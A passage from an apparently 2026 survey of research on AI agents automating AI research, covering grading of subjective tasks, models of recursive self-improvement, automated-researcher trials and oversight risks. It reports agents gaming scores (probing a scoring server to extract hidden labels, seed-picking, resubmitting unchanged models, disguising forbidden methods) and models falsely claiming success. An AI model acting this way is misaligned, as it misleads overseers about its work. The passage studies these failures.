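An AI that needs less grading can progress quickly even if all its graders are human. It might learn from existing books, apply skills from checkable tasks, or learn an expert's taste from a few examples. Greenblatt's point about internet text and Lifland's about learning from little data both concern ways to need less grading, and neither requires the AI to be a reliable judge before it starts learning.

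Subjective skills matter more for some AI research tasks than others. An AI can probably make training software more efficient without appreciating short stories. Research could then accelerate enormously while AI-written fiction improved no faster than before, so Newman could be right about fiction even if he is wrong about the pace of AI research as a whole. But research taste is itself partly subjective, and an AI without it may run many experiments that aren't worth running.

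### Amodei's remaining doubt

In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave 90% odds that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel titled *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He attributed about half of the remaining 10% to possible upheavals such as an invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, and the rest to doubt about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel.

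Patel suggested that this doubt implied a lack of confidence that models can generalize, since people become good at both verifiable and unverifiable tasks. Amodei replied that he was almost certain of success because models already applied much of what they learned from verifiable tasks to others. If he was wrong, he expected AI to master the verifiable tasks and only some of the rest.

Amodei compared this with the history of language models. GPT-1, trained on a narrow collection of fiction, generalized poorly, and GPT-2 generalized much better after training on a broad sample of the internet. He expects reinforcement learning to generalize better too as developers extend it from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks.

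The comparison is imperfect because GPT-2 trained directly on examples of what people later asked it to write, while a broad set of reinforcement learning tasks may still consist mostly of tasks that someone found a way to grade. GPT-2 had those examples because the internet contains novels, advice and almost every other kind of text. Amodei said that developers also use more subjective rewards, such as rewards based on human preferences, but these bring back the problem of weak graders.

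*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* mostly agrees with Amodei, but says that a model's skills work less well on kinds of tasks it wasn't trained on. It also argues that more work is verifiable than people think, because many difficult tasks have parts that can be checked. A Mars mission, for example, depends on many calculations with right answers. A program or a model can also check a novel for contradictions, though a consistent novel can still be dull.

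### Acceleration that leaves subjective tasks behind

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to examine whether subjective tasks matter for AI research. They distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve its own algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy.

Let A be algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of ability. The model uses elasticities, which state by what percentage one thing rises when another rises by 1%. Progress in A accelerates by itself if

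(direct effect of A on new improvements) + (effect of A on narrow capabilities × their effect on new improvements) > 1.

Broad capabilities don't appear in this condition, so an AI could speed up its own development without getting better at fiction. For broad capabilities to accelerate too, the sum must still exceed 1 after adding a term that measures how their benefit from better algorithms changes as A rises.

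Suppose the sum is 1.2, so algorithmic progress accelerates. Suppose also that each 1% rise in A reduces this benefit by 0.3%, perhaps because good training data for subjective tasks are scarce. The total then falls to 0.9, so broad capabilities would keep improving, but more and more slowly, even as algorithmic progress sped up.

The model also allows for temporary bursts of progress. If making an AI model requires two processes and AI improves only one, the other eventually accounts for most of the cost. The same arithmetic applies to the ten-day cycle, where making the experiments 1% faster initially shortens the whole cycle by about 0.8%. Once the experiments are 50 times faster, another 1% speedup shortens it by only about 0.07%.

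Cunningham and colleagues consider near-term acceleration more likely in narrow capabilities than in broad ones. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making models run more efficiently, and less in designing new architectures. AI research agents might raise benchmark scores while remaining poor at producing major breakthroughs or developing taste. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) model a related complaint, that AI agents contribute to frontier research but find only the easiest improvements.

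However, a narrow system could discover something that makes other progress easier. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, for instance, an algorithm that lets a model learn from very few examples while people are using it. Lifland also expected AI to master new fields by learning this way, but here the AI would not need broad abilities before discovering the algorithm.

They also estimate whether AI research is already accelerating by itself. They calculate that for this to happen, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, and Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since early 2025. This works out at about 9% per point, below the required 15%, because 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about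 4.

That is below the threshold, and the engineers probably overestimated their gain. But the effect per point seems to be growing, and the 15% figure depends on several rough assumptions. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the economists called the link between AI capabilities and algorithmic progress the most uncertain in the model. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, are more open to extreme outcomes. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors led to a singularity, in which growth becomes infinite, within six years. They found that bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. For subjective tasks, AI would also have to take over the grading or make it unnecessary, so the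 result doesn't settle Newman's question.

The philosopher Toby Ord shows that a singularity also requires the time for each round of improvement to fall rapidly towards zero. This could not happen if every round had to include two days of human grading. But the limit still allows very fast progress, including faster-than-exponential growth that never becomes infinite. Even with grading unchanged, the fiction team would complete 169 cycles a year instead of 36.

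## Automated researchers with and without a score to improve, 2026

By 2026, AI agents could run machine learning experiments for days with little help, so researchers could start to test some of the claims in this dispute. The agents did very well when software scored each attempt, but experts rejected their answers to open-ended research questions.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

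In April 2026 Anthropic published a trial in which nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the agents the task of predicting which of two chatbot answers is better. Reward models do this too, so the agents were in effect looking for ways to build a good grader from poor labels.

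The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion. The agents never saw the correct labels. They sent the student's predictions to a server, which returned a score called the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy after training on correct labels − teacher's accuracy).

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time. A PGR of 0.23 then means the student is right 64.6% of the time, and a PGR of 0.97 means 79.4%.

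Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 combined hours of work that cost about $18,000. One of the agents' less successful methods, which reached 0.75, kept only half of the training examples. It kept those whose weak labels best fit the student's internal representation of the text, for instance because similar examples had the same label.

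The agents worked best when each had a different but vague starting point, such as changing the weight given to each training example. Without these starting points, they quickly settled on similar ideas, though they still scored almost three times as high as the human researchers.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports how well the two best methods worked on other tasks. The best scored 0.94 on judging answers to mathematics problems and 0.47 on judging code, about double the human baseline for code. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student model worse at judging code. The researchers also tried one of the top methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using data on which answers people found helpful. The gain was half a point, which could easily be chance. They suspect they measured the model's own preferences too crudely, so this trial is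 weak evidence about whether such methods can work at full scale.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually right, so it could ignore the teacher. On coding tasks, agents ran the programs to see which worked. Some trained the same model with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. Others extracted correct labels from the server by changing one prediction, resubmitting and checking whether the score rose.

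Wen and colleagues had not foreseen these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, such as ten in hundreds of hours of work. Some shortcuts in mathematics and code even worked on the harder questions set aside to test generalization, so they recommend testing each method on entirely new datasets.

### Several scores and a hidden test

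In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) made the scoring harder to exploit. Their agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to correct ten faults in small language models, including sycophancy, deception and making unsupported claims. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. For each method, an agent wrote a short paper before seeing any results, and a monitoring model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.

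Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. For each one, software calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. As in BLEU, one low share pulls this mean down sharply, so a method that exploited one weak benchmark and made no progress on the others scored zero. Software also rejected methods that significantly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following.

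The top-ranked method improved on the untrained model for all ten faults on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains also appeared in models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. There were gains on almost every fault when measured with Petri, an automated audit that tests a model in conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. When the agents could optimize only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize.

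The researchers compared the agents with 28 people who had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. These people had up to eight hours to develop an idea and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers paid people $150 an hour.

The comparison gives the agents an advantage, because people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods had random measurement errors with a standard deviation of two points, the top one would appear about five points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

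Giving agents a person's idea to start from did not improve their results. Different starting points helped in the earlier trial, but those were vague directions. Wen and colleagues also tried giving agents specific ideas that Claude had written in advance, and this made the agents' progress much worse.

A monitoring model found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, the agent had tried to disguise a forbidden method or built training data that imitated a benchmark. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun, ranked among the top three attempts on the same fault. The true rate could be higher, since the monitor may have missed some cases.

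In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full training. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 examples, but it was optimizing for the same audit that produced the score.

Several of the ten faults involve subjective judgment, such as deciding when agreement becomes sycophancy. The agents could still work on them because people had already turned that judgment into benchmarks.

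### Research questions that experts had to judge

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions without such benchmarks. The questions came from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. An agent received each paper's central question but not its findings, and the paper's authors graded the agent's answer as they would a conference submission.

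One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect a change in the kind of data fed to a tabular model. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the model Chen and colleagues used. Each had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and separate credit for running experiments.

| Criterion | Personas | Tables |
|---|---|---|
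| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

Both papers were clear rejections, but the agents handled all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed a bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors.

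The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' early approaches. But the agents tested these ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, gave up after weak results and settled for less interesting claims. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model and, when they failed, concluded that no such signal would work. Each agent used less than half of its model budget.

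The agents did have a weak grader. A separate copy of the model reviewed each draft as a conference referee would, and the agents could also use three outside AI review tools. The model referee never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the objections that the experts made later, but mixed the serious ones with many minor ones. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and gave too much weight to the one outside tool that recommended acceptance.

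Kirgis and colleagues point out that a model able to judge research reliably could drive fast progress through reinforcement learning. Their trial can't show whether the model referee was that reliable, because both papers deserved rejection and a referee that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

The result is early evidence because it rests on only two papers. The reviewers were co-authors of the study, had their own answers to the questions, and knew that an AI had written the papers. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. But the team released the reviews and invited other experts to judge the work. A repeat of the tables experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol showed many of the same weaknesses, although that agent found and used real data instead of relying almost entirely on artificial changes.

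Blind peer review would remove some of these biases but add other problems. In 2025, one of three AI-written papers submitted to a conference workshop scored above the acceptance threshold. But when two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. AI-written papers are also cheap to produce, so people can submit many of them. If a poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, someone who submits 20 such papers has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

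The same model succeeded in one study and failed in the other, but the studies differed in more than whether agents had a score to improve. Chen and colleagues' agents could test an idea in half an hour and try again, while the NeurIPS questions required an original finding. To isolate the effect of grading, researchers would need to give agents the same open-ended question with and without a reliable grader.

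Some agents in the scored trials cheated, but Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in theirs. Their agents began with attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence was weak. Some collaborators thought that settling early for a negative result was similar to reward hacking, because the agents had to produce a paper and could not report failure instead.

### The companies' own measures

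AI companies report that agents already do much of their research work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an index in which Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task if it can complete most of the work from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the research and development, but Anthropic found no area in which it works fully autonomously.

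Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. The index measures how the work gets done, not how good it is. If a company gives agents the tasks that are easiest to check, the agents' share of the work can rise quickly without any improvement in research taste.

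In September 2026 OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated research intern, meaning a system that does clearly specified research under human direction, including some work that would take an experienced researcher days. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes people deciding what needs doing and several agents each handling limited pieces of it. The article points out that OpenAI's figure for the work it hands to agents doesn't show how many researchers the agents could replace.

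OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), this system would set its own research questions and need less supervision. That would require the kind of judgment that the agents lacked in the NeurIPS trial.

Outsiders can't easily check these reports. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says practical evidence on the subject depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies.

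### Why approval is no proof of correctness

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as intended. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that supervising automated alignment research by approving good work and rejecting bad work could fail badly. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to establish that the next one is safe. Even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone, their research could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment.

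One reason is that training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Suppose 80 of an agent's 100 papers are sound, 15 have obvious flaws and 5 have subtle ones. Reviewers approve all the sound papers but catch 80% of the obvious flaws and only 10% of the subtle ones. They approve about 88 papers, of which about 9% are flawed. Now suppose training turns all the obvious flaws into subtle ones without making any more papers sound. Reviewers then approve more papers, 98, but about 18% of them are flawed.

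This resembles the 2024 experiment in which training made wrong answers more convincing to human raters. Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to make mistakes that reviewers aren't used to looking for. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model that it is being tested.

Current models already make serious errors on hard tasks. Given impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. Many of these errors are still fairly easy to catch, but Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to become harder to catch as agents take on work that is more difficult to verify.

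Errors can also arise when people combine many results. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten clear it is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, and there is a 5% chance that this assumption is false and makes every study fail, the chance is at least one in twenty. Agents with the same weights and training data are especially likely to share such assumptions, and a large volume of research makes them harder to spot.

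In most fields, later work exposes mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research can't rely on this, because a company might deploy a dangerous model before anyone discovers the error. This part of their argument applies much less to fiction. If a grader wrongly approves dull stories, readers will complain, and the developer can correct the next model. The problem with training on approval applies to both alignment research and fiction.

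### Leike's hope and the reply

Jan Leike reported in January 2026 that his group had made little progress on fuzzy tasks that people judge badly. He also worked on the weak-to-strong trial, which reached more hopeful conclusions. The trial's researchers argue that automated research is already practical when software can grade the outcome, and that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would help with other problems. Anthropic gives the example of scoping a research project. If the agents found a training method that worked across many fields, developers could use it to teach them to evaluate such projects, even with poor labels from people.

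Bowkis and colleagues reply that developers would need to know whether the method had worked. Calculating a PGR requires correct labels, and nobody has reliable ones for whether a research plan is good or a model is safe. Developers would have to use results on other tasks to predict whether the method would transfer, and researchers don't yet understand transfer well enough to do this. Methods such as debate might improve the labels, but they lack a good way to combine evidence whose errors are related.

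The evidence so far partly supports both views. A method discovered on chatbot answers worked almost perfectly on mathematics but was only half as effective on code. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to research that is hard to supervise. They note that the agents have no score to improve when a fault is new or rare and has no benchmark.

### Whether automated research has produced better graders

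For subjective tasks, this matters more than how many experiments agents can run, because if AI could reliably grade prose or advice, human grading would no longer limit the speed of progress.

The weak-to-strong trial comes closest to a positive answer. The agents built a judge of chatbot answers that was much better than its weak teacher. But the correct labels came largely from people, because the training data and part of the test data were drawn from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two collections of human ratings. The agents could not see those labels, but the server used labels to score every submission. A perfect PGR of 1 means only that the judge matched a student trained on correct labels. The trial therefore showed how a developer might need fewer human labels for training, but not how to build a grader with better judgment than the people who supplied the labels.

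A high PGR also doesn't show that a grader is safe to use as a reward. Wen and colleagues measured the grader's accuracy on a fixed set of answers, but a model trained against it would write new kinds of answers. Earlier reward models became misleading when models were trained against them. A stronger test would be to train a chatbot with the improved grader and ask people who had no part in the work whether its answers were better.

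Meta's automatically revised rubrics are a second example. A language model did much of the work of building that grader, but the gold standard was published human writing, and the researchers who designed the system made the final human judgments.

So automation has gotten more use out of human judgment by reusing existing ratings and books. This could speed up progress a lot where such material is plentiful. There is less evidence that it can help where few reliable human judgments exist, or where the aim is to surpass the best human work.

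### Predicting which research ideas will work

Wen and colleagues question whether automated researchers need research taste, if taste means only the ability to choose directions that turn out well. Agents that can run many cheap experiments might use trial and error to find the directions an expert would have chosen.

This works when results can be evaluated quickly. Testing 150 methods for half an hour each takes 75 hours of GPU time. If an expert had to spend a day evaluating each result, the same search would take 150 working days. Chen and colleagues raise a related concern about faults that appear only after an agent has worked for days. Each test would take so long that agents could try far fewer ideas, so choosing good ones would matter more.

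One proposal is to train a model to predict whether an idea will work before anyone runs the experiment, extending 2025 research on such forecasts. The experiment's result would serve as the correct answer, so the model could learn from thousands of past results without experts rating each idea. Automated researchers could supply especially useful data because they record their failures, which published papers usually leave out.

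A forecaster of this kind would learn which method is likely to raise a given score. People would still have chosen the score, and predicting it well doesn't show whether it measures anything important. In the NeurIPS trial, the agents had more trouble deciding what evidence would answer the question and when to start over, and they couldn't have learned either from a benchmark result.

Chen and colleagues also tried to encourage novelty, a quality often associated with taste, by having two agents accept only methods that a model judge rated as novel. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. In the Petri audit, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy, so novelty alone was a poor guide to which method would work.

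To train a model to recognize important questions, a developer would need examples of questions that proved important. Expert ratings could provide them quickly, but the NeurIPS committees show how much experts disagree even about finished papers. Later influence on other researchers might be a better measure, but it takes longer to appear and depends on what people choose to pursue.
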